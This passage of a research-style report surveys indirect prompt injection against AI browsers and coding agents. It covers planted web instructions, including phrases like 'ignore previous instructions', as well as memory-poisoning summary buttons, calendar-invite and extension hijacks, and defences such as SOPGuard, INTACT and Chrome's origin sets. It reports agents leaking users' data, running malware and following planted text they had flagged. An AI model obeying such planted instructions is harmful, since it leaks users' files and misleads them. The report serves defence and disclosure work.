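The real number of planted instructions is higher, because the search would miss most text in other languages, text inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show the instruction only to AI agents. It would probably also have missed Zenity's calendar invitation, which didn't tell Comet to drop the user's request. One of the paper's main findings is that 99% of the instructions try to replace the model's task outright. But a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" will mostly find attempts to do that, so subtler wording may be much more common than the remaining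 1% suggests.

### Who plants instructions, and why

Website operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that other people publish on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts, the route by which Brave's researchers took over a Perplexity account. But these were spread over 81 of the 285 hosts, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where people post the most comments.

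Khodayari and colleagues inferred each author's aim from the text, using all 15,387 instructions. One instruction can have several aims.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Restrict use of the content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse personal details |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in a form |
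| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |

Nine of the 13 attempts to obtain data were aimed at the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions and none of the user's data. The other four were aimed at secrets. Another 157 instructions, listed in the table as disruption, were meant to get a command run, such as one to delete a database.

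The paper classes disruption as offensive, but many of the people who plant these instructions would probably call it self-defence. The main targets appear to be scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. A site operator who feeds them random numbers may only want them to go away. A user's assistant could still follow the same instructions and return a useless summary.

The instructions also come from fewer separate authors than the totals suggest. Just 54 templates account for 95% of them. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the hosts in the combined data, and a header named X-LLM appeared on 1,017. These are probably the same servers, and a single shared configuration could explain nearly all of them.

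Khodayari and colleagues describe the instructions as long-lived. Among the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time. However, the sample included only pages that still had the text in October 2025, so it missed any instructions that operators had removed before then. In January 2026, the team rechecked the instructions embedded in page elements and found that about a third had gone, some because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.

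### Why the surveys give different figures

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) covers several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. Google also started by searching for typical phrases, then used Gemini to classify each match by purpose, and finished with a human review. Most of what it found fell into five groups: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search engine optimisation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and malicious instructions. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never stops loading.

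Unit 42's March 2026 report describes 12 cases of planted instructions, drawing on data collected by Palo Alto Networks' security systems. They include a page that told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, a spa that wanted only positive reviews, and a blog that asked for the word "cabbage" five million times.

| | Khodayari and colleagues | Google | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Half of one Common Crawl edition, plus Censys and Shodan | Several Common Crawl editions | Palo Alto Networks' telemetry |
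| Pages searched | 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl | 2–3 billion per edition | Not given |
| Instructions found | 15,387 | Not given | Not given |
| Attempts to obtain data | 13 | "A small number" | One of the 12 cases |
| Destructive commands | At most 157, or 1% | "A number of websites" | 14.2% |

Of the three sources, only Khodayari and colleagues report both how many planted instructions they found and how many pages they searched, so only they provide an estimate of prevalence.

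Most of the gap between 1% and 14.2% for destructive commands probably comes from the samples, since a security company's telemetry is likely to contain more malicious pages than a general archive does. About half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found are in HTTP headers, which are missing from Unit 42's list of delivery methods, but leaving the headers out would raise the 1% to about 2% at most. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the web became more dangerous between the two studies.

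The two teams also define hidden text differently. Unit 42 classes 37.8% of its cases as visible, including text in a page's footer. Khodayari and colleagues classed only 5.1% of the instructions in page elements as visible, but they counted text as hidden if it was outside the visible part of the window or if its contrast fell below an accessibility guideline. Plenty of readable grey text would fail that guideline.

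Unit 42 concludes that attackers are already using planted instructions. Its best evidence is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", on a page with 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad-checking system in real use. It also rates severity by what the text asks for, so a plain request to delete a database counts as critical even if no model would obey it.

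Google was more cautious. It found few advanced attacks and no significant use of the data theft methods that researchers published in 2025. But it reported that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, readers can't tell whether that means a rise from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's post and a report that the security company Forcepoint published the same week. Its headline is stronger than Google's evidence supports.

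### From the page to the assistant

Many of the instructions in these surveys would never reach a browser assistant. Neither Firefox's prompt nor Chromium's page format includes HTTP headers, though a scraper that saves the server's whole response would get them.

The rate of planted instructions was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and highest on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million. Because people visit popular sites more often, an ordinary visit is less likely to involve planted instructions than the average across the archive implies. Rates were higher on job boards and shopping sites, including some popular ones.

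To test whether models would follow planted instructions, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions from live pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). The closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, followed it in five of their 800 runs.

When given a page as plain text, the models followed the planted instructions in 3.9% of runs, and the smallest models did so in 8%. With the page's HTML code, the rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the code shows that the text was hidden. But some of that drop came from pages too long for the model to process, which caused errors in 20% of the HTML runs. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

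These rates are well below many of those from the laboratory attacks, as one would expect from text that is mostly stock phrases aimed at no particular product. They measure how models handle today's crude instructions and can't be used to predict how models would handle text that an attacker had tested on the victim's own browser. The team tested only summaries, without tools, so the 81 successes produced odd answers and didn't expose any files.

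### Companies that plant recommendations

The "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier are the best-documented commercial use of planted instructions. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that its researchers had examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to write a promotion into an assistant's memory.

All of the prompts asked the assistant to remember something. Most of the examples Microsoft printed named the company behind the prompt as a trusted or authoritative source for later answers. The most aggressive ones stored whole passages of marketing copy, including product features and selling points. Several prompts came from health and finance sites, where biased advice could do real damage, and one came from a security vendor. The companies needed little skill, because free tools generate the buttons,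 which are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft describes the companies as "legitimate businesses, not threat actors" and compares the practice to adware and to the manipulation of search results. The comparison is fair, because the prompts make the assistant more likely to recommend the company but don't ask for the user's files or messages or send the company anything private. The user still loses something, because they asked for a summary and got a lasting change to their assistant that nobody had mentioned.

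There is also a security risk because, as Microsoft points out, many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to trust the site may also trust what strangers write there.

The figure of 50 counts different prompts. It doesn't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry, or how many later answers changed. Microsoft gives its business customers a query that finds employees who clicked such links, so it could probably count clicks, but its post gives no total. The post's examples of harm, such as a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. The real number of companies is probably above 31, since the sample would miss any button that never appears in an email.

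The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a database of AI incidents. One AI-generated entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), misreports the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

### No confirmed victims found

Searches up to early December 2026 found only demonstrations, and no confirmed case of an outsider stealing a real user's files or mail through an AI browser. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes Zenity's attacks at Black Hat in alarming terms, but researchers staged them. LayerX's agents leaked a harmless test file. Weizman, who hijacked five assistants with a browser extension, said he had seen no real attacks of that kind, according to Xakep.

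Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, writes that such attacks are "already manifesting in practice" and that planted text on Reddit has led agents to leak users' login codes. At least one of the sources for this is Brave's report, in which Brave's own researchers played both the user and the attacker. Iqbal's claim that planted instructions appear on live websites is better supported.

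The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none. A hijacked agent uses the victim's own browser and login, and it opens mail and web addresses as it normally does. Security Arsenal, a security firm, notes that defenders have no crash or malformed input to look for. The victim may not notice anything either, because the agent can still finish the task they gave it. If a criminal uses a stolen password months later, the victim will probably blame a phishing email or a breach at another company.

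If criminals were using planted instructions to steal mail from thousands of people, some victims or employers would probably have traced and reported the losses by now. A large campaign on public pages should also have left more than the handful of requests for data that the web surveys found. A few targeted thefts are much harder to rule out, because an attacker who wants one person's mail can send an email or a calendar invitation, and neither would appear in Common Crawl.

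## Tests of defences that limit what an assistant can reach

Because training can't guarantee that a model will never follow a planted instruction, some researchers design defences that limit the harm a deceived model can do. Perplexity's block on file:// addresses is a simple example. The more general defences below restrict where an assistant can send data or which actions it can take. They all make the assistant less useful in some way, because users also ask assistants to move data between sites.

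### A rule that counts sources

Trail of Bits proposes that the browser keep a list of the origins of every page and attachment in the conversation. Each file counts as an origin of its own. The list decides which requests the assistant may make:

- with no origin on the list, it may make any request;
- with one origin, it may make requests only to that origin;
- with two or more, it may make no requests, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model.

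In the calendar attack, Comet reads the invitation, which puts Google Calendar on the list. Comet can still accept the meeting, because that request goes to Google Calendar. When the planted text directs Comet to the attacker's website, the browser blocks the request, which stops the attack.

Suppose instead that the user visits the attacker's site and asks for a summary. The attacker's site is then on the list, and Comet can't open a file on the disk because the file has a different origin. If the user had already attached that file to the conversation, the list would have two entries, and Comet could answer questions about both sources but couldn't send anything to anyone.

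The rule would also block a lot of ordinary work. A user might ask the assistant to add the appointment in a dentist's email to the calendar. Gmail and Google Calendar have different hosts, so they are different origins even though Google runs both, and the assistant would have to stop after reading the email. Web search is also a problem because it returns text from many sites. Trail of Bits would allow a search only while the list is empty. If the rule were applied strictly, the assistant couldn't then open any of the results.

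Theft within a single site would still be possible. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account, and when the user asked for a summary, the assistant collected contact names or parts of other messages. An assistant that can type on the page could send these to the attacker through Instagram's chat, because the rule allows requests to Instagram.

Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research and reports no tests of it. For the short term, it suggests running the assistant's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. That would keep private accounts out of reach, but the assistant could no longer manage the user's mail unless the user signed in again in that browser.

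### Labels that follow the data

The Trail of Bits rule treats everything in the context as a single mixture. A more precise defence would track which site each piece of text came from. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often agents carry data between sites without such a defence, then built one called SOPGuard.

Their test, SOPBench, uses pairs of pages. The agent first does a task on a page with private information, such as an airline booking. The user then asks for something harmless on another site, such as a reply to a Reddit post, but an attacker has planted instructions there to include the private details. The test covers ten kinds of private page and five kinds of destination, and nearly all the pages are imitations the researchers generated to avoid using real data. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data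 the attacker wanted, so partial leaks don't appear in the results.

BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, leaked the data in 3% to 100% of runs when it used the model GPT-5.4 and the researchers wrote the attacks by hand. The rate was lowest for recruitment records sent to Reddit. Nearly every kind of data reached Google Forms in every run, perhaps because filling in a form already involves supplying details. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Attacks that a program had refined over many attempts succeeded more often. With one older agent, they raised the leak rate for airline data sent to Reddit from 42% to 84%.

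BrowserOS also moved data between sites when nobody attacked it. The researchers embedded a page from one site in a page from another, then asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on it. The agent copied the embedded page's data into the box in every run. It's debatable whether this is a violation, because the user asked for a summary of the whole page, but many users wouldn't notice that part of it came from another site. When the agent visited two separate pages with no planted text, the researchers saw no leaks.

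SOPGuard adds four steps to BrowserOS:

1. When the agent reads a page, the software stores the text with a label giving the page's origin.
2. When the model produces something new, such as a summary or an average, the software asks the model which stored items it used. The new text receives all of their labels. If it draws on items with label sets O₁ and O₂, its own set is O₁ ∪ O₂.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, the software compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
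4. If any label differs, the software pauses and shows a pop-up that names the origins, with buttons to approve or deny the transfer.

With SOPGuard, the violation rate on SOPBench fell to zero, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Scores on three general tests of browser agents hardly changed, and the researchers found no statistically significant loss on any of them. With GPT-5.4, for example, the Mind2Web score went from 0.328 to 0.324. The agents completed all 100 harmless tasks involving several sites, both with and without SOPGuard. SOPGuard makes extra calls to the model, which cost money, but the paper doesn't give the amount.

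A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so the result of zero violations shows only that the software caught the leaks. The researchers didn't test the pop-up on people, so it's unknown whether they would have pressed "Deny".

SOPGuard also relies on a model in its second step. Ordinary code compares the origins, but its accuracy depends on the labels the model assigns. Labels from GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 closely matched those of human annotators, with an average overlap of at least 0.955 out of 1. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. An attacker could try to make the model name the wrong source, so that stolen data appears to belong on the attacker's page. When the researchers tried this, hand-written attacks barely raised the violation rate, and automated ones raised it slightly after many more attempts.

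The software could avoid this by labelling everything with every origin the agent has visited, which rests on the same assumption as the Trail of Bits rule. When the researchers tried this approach for comparison, most of the labels were wrong, so users would have faced constant false warnings.

SOPGuard's published tests also do not cover data sent out inside a web address, which is how the stolen credentials left in the calendar attack. The check applies when the agent types into a page, so a vendor adopting SOPGuard would need to check addresses in the same way.

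Even so, tracking the data looks more promising than detecting the attack. The researchers gave five detection programs pages with and without planted instructions. One, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the attacks, depending on the site. Another, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of clean pages.

### Google's lists of relevant sites

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, a defence of this kind that Google has built into its browser. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins and sorts them into two groups. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. The browser withholds everything else, including embedded frames from unrelated sites. This allows the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a basket at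 a supermarket, which the Trail of Bits rule would prevent.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but no raw text from web pages. This would help against the calendar attack, in which planted text led Comet to treat opening another website as part of accepting a meeting. The critic would not receive that text, so it would only have to judge whether accepting a meeting requires visiting an unfamiliar site.

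Chrome also has a check in ordinary code that limits addresses written by the model to known, public ones. This should stop an agent from opening a new address that it has put a password into, because that address would not be publicly known.

In Chrome, Google's software decides which sites are relevant, using a version of the critic when the agent wants to visit a new origin. If it is too strict, it may hide a payment form that a shop loads from another company, and the purchase fails. It may also be too generous and put an attacker's site on the list. No list can separate the mailbox from a stranger's text when a user asks for help with the stranger's message, because both are relevant.

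Parker gives no measured results for the design, and Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable origins, not the read-only ones. That fits Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding early in 2026 that Gemini in Chrome read embedded frames from other sites. In August, Zenity reported taking over a computer through the same product. Whatever protections Chrome had by then were not enough, though Zenity's results don't show which of them failed.

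Roesner told the University of Washington that her team's exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave had been good, but that how to make these browsers safe "is still an open question".

### Reading a page one element at a time

Hiding unrelated frames helps only if the browser can identify who wrote each part of a page, and often it can't. Many sites run scripts from advertisers and other companies. When such a script adds a button to the page, the browser treats the button as the site's own. Iqbal examined 1,270 real home pages and found that the browser's usual method missed 58.7% of the elements, such as links, buttons and paragraphs, that outside companies had created or changed. Chrome's agent would treat all the missed elements as part of the main site.

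Iqbal's own defence, INTACT, records which script made or altered each element and what the element can do. A link can open a page, for instance, but a paragraph can't do anything. INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short record of the steps chosen so far. For each element, the model decides whether the task requires a click, some typing or a selection, and ordinary code ties that decision to the element shown. If a paragraph tells the model to click a link elsewhere on the page, the model can't choose that link while it is being shown the paragraph. INTACT asks the user before acting on any element from an outside company.

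To test INTACT without relying on the model to resist attacks, Iqbal told the model to obey planted instructions, then inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages. A conventional agent that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led the model to propose an action, such as a click, and none of those actions could go ahead without the user's consent.

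In 545 of the attacks, the attacker used planted text to try to get the agent to click something elsewhere on the page. The model proposed a click in only eight of these, each time on the planted note itself. Clicking the note does nothing, so INTACT would have rejected the step. In the other 546, the attacker tried to get the agent to copy information from the page into the attacker's own form field. The model proposed using the attacker's field or button, which can look like a normal part of a form, in 132 of these. It never copied the information, because it couldn't see the rest of the page when deciding.

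INTACT took 83 seconds to plan a typical task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional agent. Planning also cost about twice as much, though still less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds but has not built that version.

The loss of usefulness is harder to judge. Iqbal reports that INTACT lost functionality on 3.7% of tasks, counting those where an automated judge approved only the conventional agent's plan. The same judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, against 4.9% for the conventional agent, and its verdict was inconclusive for about a third of each system's plans. Nobody carried the plans out, so the real loss could be larger. INTACT's design also prevents its model from comparing two prices, because the model sees only one element at a time.

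INTACT also trusts whatever the site itself delivers, so it would treat a Reddit comment as Reddit's and a calendar invitation as Google's, even if an attacker wrote them. The text still couldn't direct a click elsewhere on the page. But if the comment contained a link, INTACT might follow it without asking, because it would treat the link as Reddit's too. Iqbal also leaves out attacks that span several pages, as most of the thefts from Comet did.

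CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, splits the work between two models. According to Trail of Bits, one plans the task from the user's request alone, while the other reads untrusted content but has no tools. Tags record where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and ordinary code checks the tags before any tool runs. If an attacker planted text requesting a confidential document, the code would block the email because the attacker isn't among the document's permitted recipients. These checks depend on policies that someone must first write correctly for each kind of task.

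### Asking the user

SOPGuard, Chrome and INTACT all leave some decisions to the user, and those safeguards work only if the user decides well. Chrome, for example, prompts the user before its agent opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to prompt the user before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message, but it must first recognise that the action is sensitive.

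Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people decide whether to let an assistant share their data. They recruited 205 adults in the United States and discarded two invalid sets of answers. Participants trained an imaginary assistant on a website built for the study, and each answered 20 questions about whether it could share certain data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. The options were to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

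The researchers began by asking participants about privacy, which tends to make people more cautious, and warned them at every decision that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much.

Participants still shared far more than necessary. 97.0% approved at least one unnecessary request, and nobody got every decision right. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Even when they knew it was unnecessary, they shared it in more than a third of cases. They were more careful with some kinds of data, and withheld social security numbers in 46.3% of cases where the task required them.

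The scenarios were imaginary, so participants risked nothing, and some may have been more careless than they would be with their own passport number. But they also had fresh warnings and only 20 decisions to make, whereas a person who sees such questions every day may start to press "Approve" without reading them. Wu and colleagues call this permission fatigue and cite earlier research on phones and voice assistants, but their study was too short to measure it.

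Users can probably answer permission prompts more easily when the prompts are rare and specific. INTACT would have interrupted the user on only 112 of its 1,091 harmless tasks, and about half of those involved consent dialogs on the page. SOPGuard's pop-up names the sites involved, so a user who sees that an airline's data is about to go to Reddit has a fair chance of noticing the problem. VS Code asks once, in advance, whether the user trusts a project. This interrupts the user less, but they must answer before knowing what the files will do.

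Wu and colleagues propose that software learn to answer for the user, which would reduce the number of questions the user has to answer. Their model predicted participants' choices correctly 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it decided only the cases it was confident about. But the model is judged by how often it agrees with the user, so if it learns from people who share too much, it may learn to do the same.

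### Which faults the defences address

The table compares these defences by the three kinds of fault found in the reported cases.

| Defence | Attacker's wording steers the model | Surrounding software fails | Design gives too much access | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' origin rule | Blocks requests to other sites | Little help | Limits where data can go | Blocks most tasks that use two sites |
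| SOPGuard | Stops text from one site before the agent types it into another | Little help | Ends automatic transfers between sites | Up to 5.79% slower, with more pop-ups |
| Agent Origin Sets and the critic | Limits the sites and vetoes actions that don't fit the task | Little help | Narrows access for each task | Not published |
| INTACT | Ties each decision to one element | Little help | Limits actions to what an element can do | Much slower planning and some lost tasks |
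| Asking the user | Works if the user refuses | Works if the attacker can't answer the question | Leaves access in place | Interruptions and habitual approval |

Developers still have to fix most faults in ordinary code by repairing the code itself. When Forever Security's browser extension forced a prompt on an assistant, the prompt arrived as the user's own request. Google's critic compares each action with that request, so it would probably approve what the attacker wanted. The defences are also software and can contain the same sort of mistake that let Zenity get around Comet's file:// block.

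None of these defences prevents a false summary. When the traveller asks for a summary of the guesthouse page with the rival's planted review, that page's origin is the only one on Trail of Bits' list, and the assistant needs no further requests. SOPGuard has nothing to check because the assistant types nothing into another site. Chrome lets the model read the page because it is relevant to the task, and the critic has no suspicious action to veto. INTACT limits what an assistant does on a page, and Iqbal left requests for summaries out of the tests. Asking the traveller for permission to read the page would be pointless, since they have just asked for a summary of it.

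A browser can keep planted text out of a summary only by keeping it from the model. That works for an advertisement in a frame, which Firefox leaves out and few readers would miss. But the rival's text is in the reviews, which the traveller may have wanted summarised.

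## The disclosure record: how vendors judged and repaired the reports

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to act before publishing. The vendor then decides whether the report describes a real flaw, whether to repair it, and whether to pay a reward (a bug bounty). A vendor that reproduces and repairs a flaw confirms the researchers' claim. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the vendor may have found a mistake in the report or may draw the trust boundary elsewhere.

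The table lists cases with a public date or decision, and a dash marks a missing detail. Zenity Labs published the fullest timeline, which covers the calendar attack on Comet. Most dates for the coding tools come from Help Net Security, and most bounty details come from The Hacker News.

| Case | Reported | Vendor's decision | Repaired | Days | CVE | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | Accepted | May 2025 | About four months | CVE-2025-32711 | — |
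| Claude Code, leak through address lookups | 26 May 2025 | Accepted | 6 June 2025 | 11 | CVE-2025-55284 | — |
| Three extensions for Claude Desktop | 3 July 2025 | Accepted | By 19 September 2025 | 78 at most | — | — |
| Comet, local files | 22 October 2025 | Accepted | First repair 23 January 2026, confirmed 13 February | 114 | — | — |
| Chrome, Gemini panel | — | Accepted | Early January 2026 | — | CVE-2026-0628 | $7,000 |
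| Edge, hijacked by an extension | — | Accepted | 2 July 2026 | — | CVE-2026-55945 | $5,000 |
| Comet, hijacked by an extension | — | Accepted | — | — | None | $7,000 |
| Claude for Chrome, ClaudeBleed | 27 April 2026 | Already known | 6 May 2026, in part | 9 | — | — |
| Claude for Chrome, two later reports | May 2026 | Closed | None by 14 July 2026 | — | — | — |
| Claude Desktop, Noma's report | 4 July 2026 | Accepted | 17 August 2026 | 44 | — | — |
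| Claude Desktop, Forever's report | 23 July 2026 | Declined | 17 August 2026 | 25 | — | — |
| Claude Code, file from outside the project | July 2026 | Closed | — | — | — | — |
| Codex, local files | 27 July 2026 | No reply | None by 29 October 2026 | Over 94 | — | — |
| VS Code, local files | — | Declined | None by 29 October 2026 | — | — | — |
| Cursor, commands from a page | 10 September 2026 | No reply | 1 October 2026 | 21 | — | — |
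| ChatGPT, shared link | 18 October 2026 | Accepted | By 26 October 2026 | 8 at most | — | $5,000 |

### What the waiting times measure

Perplexity took 43 days to contact Zenity about the file theft and another 50 to issue its first repair. After Zenity reported a way around that repair, Perplexity issued a second patch in only 15 days. Much of the 114 days was therefore probably spent waiting rather than programming. Zenity had planned to publish after 90 days but extended the deadline to 120 so that Perplexity could finish.

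Cursor was much faster, but it never replied to Forever Security. GitHub repaired the false address bar in Copilot on 13 October, before Forever had filed a report. So a vendor's silence is weak evidence that it is doing nothing. By 29 October, however, OpenAI had been silent about Codex for three months, and the flaw was still open.

The bounties are also a poor measure of danger. Forever received $5,000 from Microsoft, $900 from Opera and $600 from Anthropic for much the same result, control of the agent and nothing more.

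### A report without a strong injection

OpenAI declined the University of Washington's report on Atlas because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe their Atlas attack as a full proof of concept, though with a simplified injection, so they and OpenAI seem to disagree about what counts as complete. The researchers had tested what the browser would allow once an injection succeeded, because other people regularly publish successful injections.

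OpenAI's requirement discourages speculative reports. Anyone can write that a model might one day obey a hostile page, and a company that paid for such reports would receive many of them. But the requirement also makes OpenAI's judgment of the browser's design depend on how the model behaves.

A fairer test would assess the browser's design and the model's behavior separately. OpenAI could instruct its own model to obey the hostile page, as Iqbal did when testing INTACT, and see whether any ordinary code stops the transfer. It could then measure how often the model follows such pages without that instruction. OpenAI could use the first result to decide whether to change the design, and the second to decide how urgently. Zenity's attacks in August, which it blamed on Atlas's ability to work across origins, suggest that the design deserved attention when the university reported it.

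Brave, Google and Microsoft sent the university thoughtful replies. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had sent none when the paper came out, more than 60 days after the researchers notified them. Firefox was the most limited of the seven and had the least to fix.

### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports on local files by citing Workspace Trust, the prompt in which a user confirms that they trust a project folder. Anthropic gave the same reason when it closed a report from the security company Tego AI as "Informative". According to Tego AI (2026), a project could make Claude Code send the model a file from elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic replied that the prompt is the security boundary because accepting it already gives a project broad rights to read, edit and run things.

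There is a good argument for this, since developers usually have to run a project's code to work on it, and code that runs with their rights can read their files anyway. Anthropic has also enforced the boundary when Claude Code acted before the user had confirmed a project. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious project run commands and steal keys. Forkast reports that the keys could be sent out before the trust prompt appeared. Anthropic repaired these flaws and, according to ETN's Finnish-language article *Check Point löysi kriittisiä haavoittuvuuksia Anthropicin koodaustyökalusta*, now blocks that traffic until the user has confirmed the project.

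The researchers object that vendors rely too heavily on the trust prompt. Tomer Niv of Tego AI says users must answer it "at the least informed moment possible", before they have seen what the project does. Weizman says that a coding tool is unusable without trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". At least one vendor's documentation supports his claim that the tool is unusable without trust. In *Security*, the data company Snowflake explains that its coding assistant shows a trust prompt in place of the chat and does not run in a folder until the user accepts.

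Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* also reports that after a user trusts a project, coding agents may load its changed settings without asking again. It recommends tying trust to the content instead of the folder's location. A case in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) shows why this matters. Forever found a file on a customer's computer with planted instructions for Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the attempt, and nobody knows how the file got there.

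Websites can save files to the Downloads folder without asking, and Codex trusts that folder once the user has worked in it. That trust extends to files that arrive later, which the user has not vouched for. In Forever's tests, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Unlike the files in the demonstrations, this one came from an unknown outsider, although the attempt failed and targeted a coding agent rather than a browser.

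One test of the vendors' position is whether a trusted project stays within the vendor's own limits. Claude Desktop and VS Code restrict a local page to its project folder. A page that reads the rest of the disk breaks that restriction, whatever the user clicked, so by this test both refusals were wrong.

Codex had no such restriction. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that commands may read widely because development tools need files outside the project, but the default settings block network access so that commands can't upload what they read. That is a reasonable compromise for commands, but Forever's page could both read and upload files, which defeats the purpose even if the sandbox was never meant to cover pages.

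Nobody in this dispute has published an experiment on whether users understand the prompt. A researcher could give developers a mix of harmless and malicious projects, including some that change after developers trust them. The researcher would count how many of each kind developers refuse to trust, then ask them what they thought they had allowed. If developers trust both kinds equally often, the prompt records their consent without protecting them.

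Anthropic declined Forever's 23 July report on Claude Desktop but accepted Noma's 24 July report, which is hard to reconcile because the two most likely described the same flaw. Anthropic had already accepted a report from Noma dated 4 July, so it may have treated the second as evidence that its repair had failed, whereas Forever had no earlier accepted report. If so, the outcome depended on who sent the report. Anthropic could test this by giving both reports, without names or dates, to staff who have seen neither.

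### Refused by design, or closed and still open

Vendors' decisions often depend more on the kind of fault than on the harm. The security company Koi Security reported in July 2025 that three of Anthropic's own extensions for Claude Desktop could run an attacker's commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* attributes this to code that did not sanitize its input. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 8.9 and fixed it.

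LayerX later reported that a calendar entry could also lead Claude to run an attacker's code through extensions of this kind, with the same result for the victim. This time each extension worked as intended, and the danger arose because Claude could combine them freely. Anthropic declined to act because the behaviour fitted its design, according to The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*.

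A vendor may close a report that describes a real flaw. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* recounts how Anthropic rejected a report of file theft as out of scope, then said on 30 October 2025 that such theft was in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the flaw as still open in January 2026, when it also affected a new Anthropic product.

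The argument over Claude for Chrome is similar. Shrivastava's *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* reports that LayerX told Anthropic on 27 April 2026 about ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let other extensions direct Claude, and that Anthropic said it already knew. Anthropic issued a patch on 6 May, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic Claude in Chrome Extension Vulnerable to Hijacking*, but LayerX called it a partial fix.

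Manifold Security then reported two related flaws. Anthropic reviewed the reports within a day and closed them. According to Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail*, Anthropic said that an internal report already covered one flaw and that outsiders could not reach the other.

Both flaws were still present eight versions later. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) is unusually good evidence, because the outlet examined the current version itself instead of relying on Manifold. It also found no direct remote path to the second flaw, which supports Anthropic's reason for giving it a low priority. The first is harder to excuse, since closing a report as a duplicate implies that the company accepts that the problem is real. Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome*, an article in Romanian,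 reports that Google plans to ban Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants, which may reduce the danger, but only when Google spots the extension.

### Why injection findings often have no CVE

Prompt injection is a poor fit for CVE records, which normally name a product, the affected versions and the fault so that users know what to update.

An attack may work without any faulty line of code. Zenity says its Comet attack did not exploit a traditional software vulnerability, because the browser did what its developers had built it to do. Mint Security describes a demonstration in which a blog comment controlled a small browser agent, and writes that the attack has no CVE because the model "behaved exactly as designed". But a missing check can be as much a fault as a wrong one, and Perplexity stopped the file theft by adding a check to its code.

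When a vendor fixes an online service by changing a model or filter on its own servers, users have nothing to install, and the vendor may see no need for a public notice. Vendors can still obtain identifiers for such flaws, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

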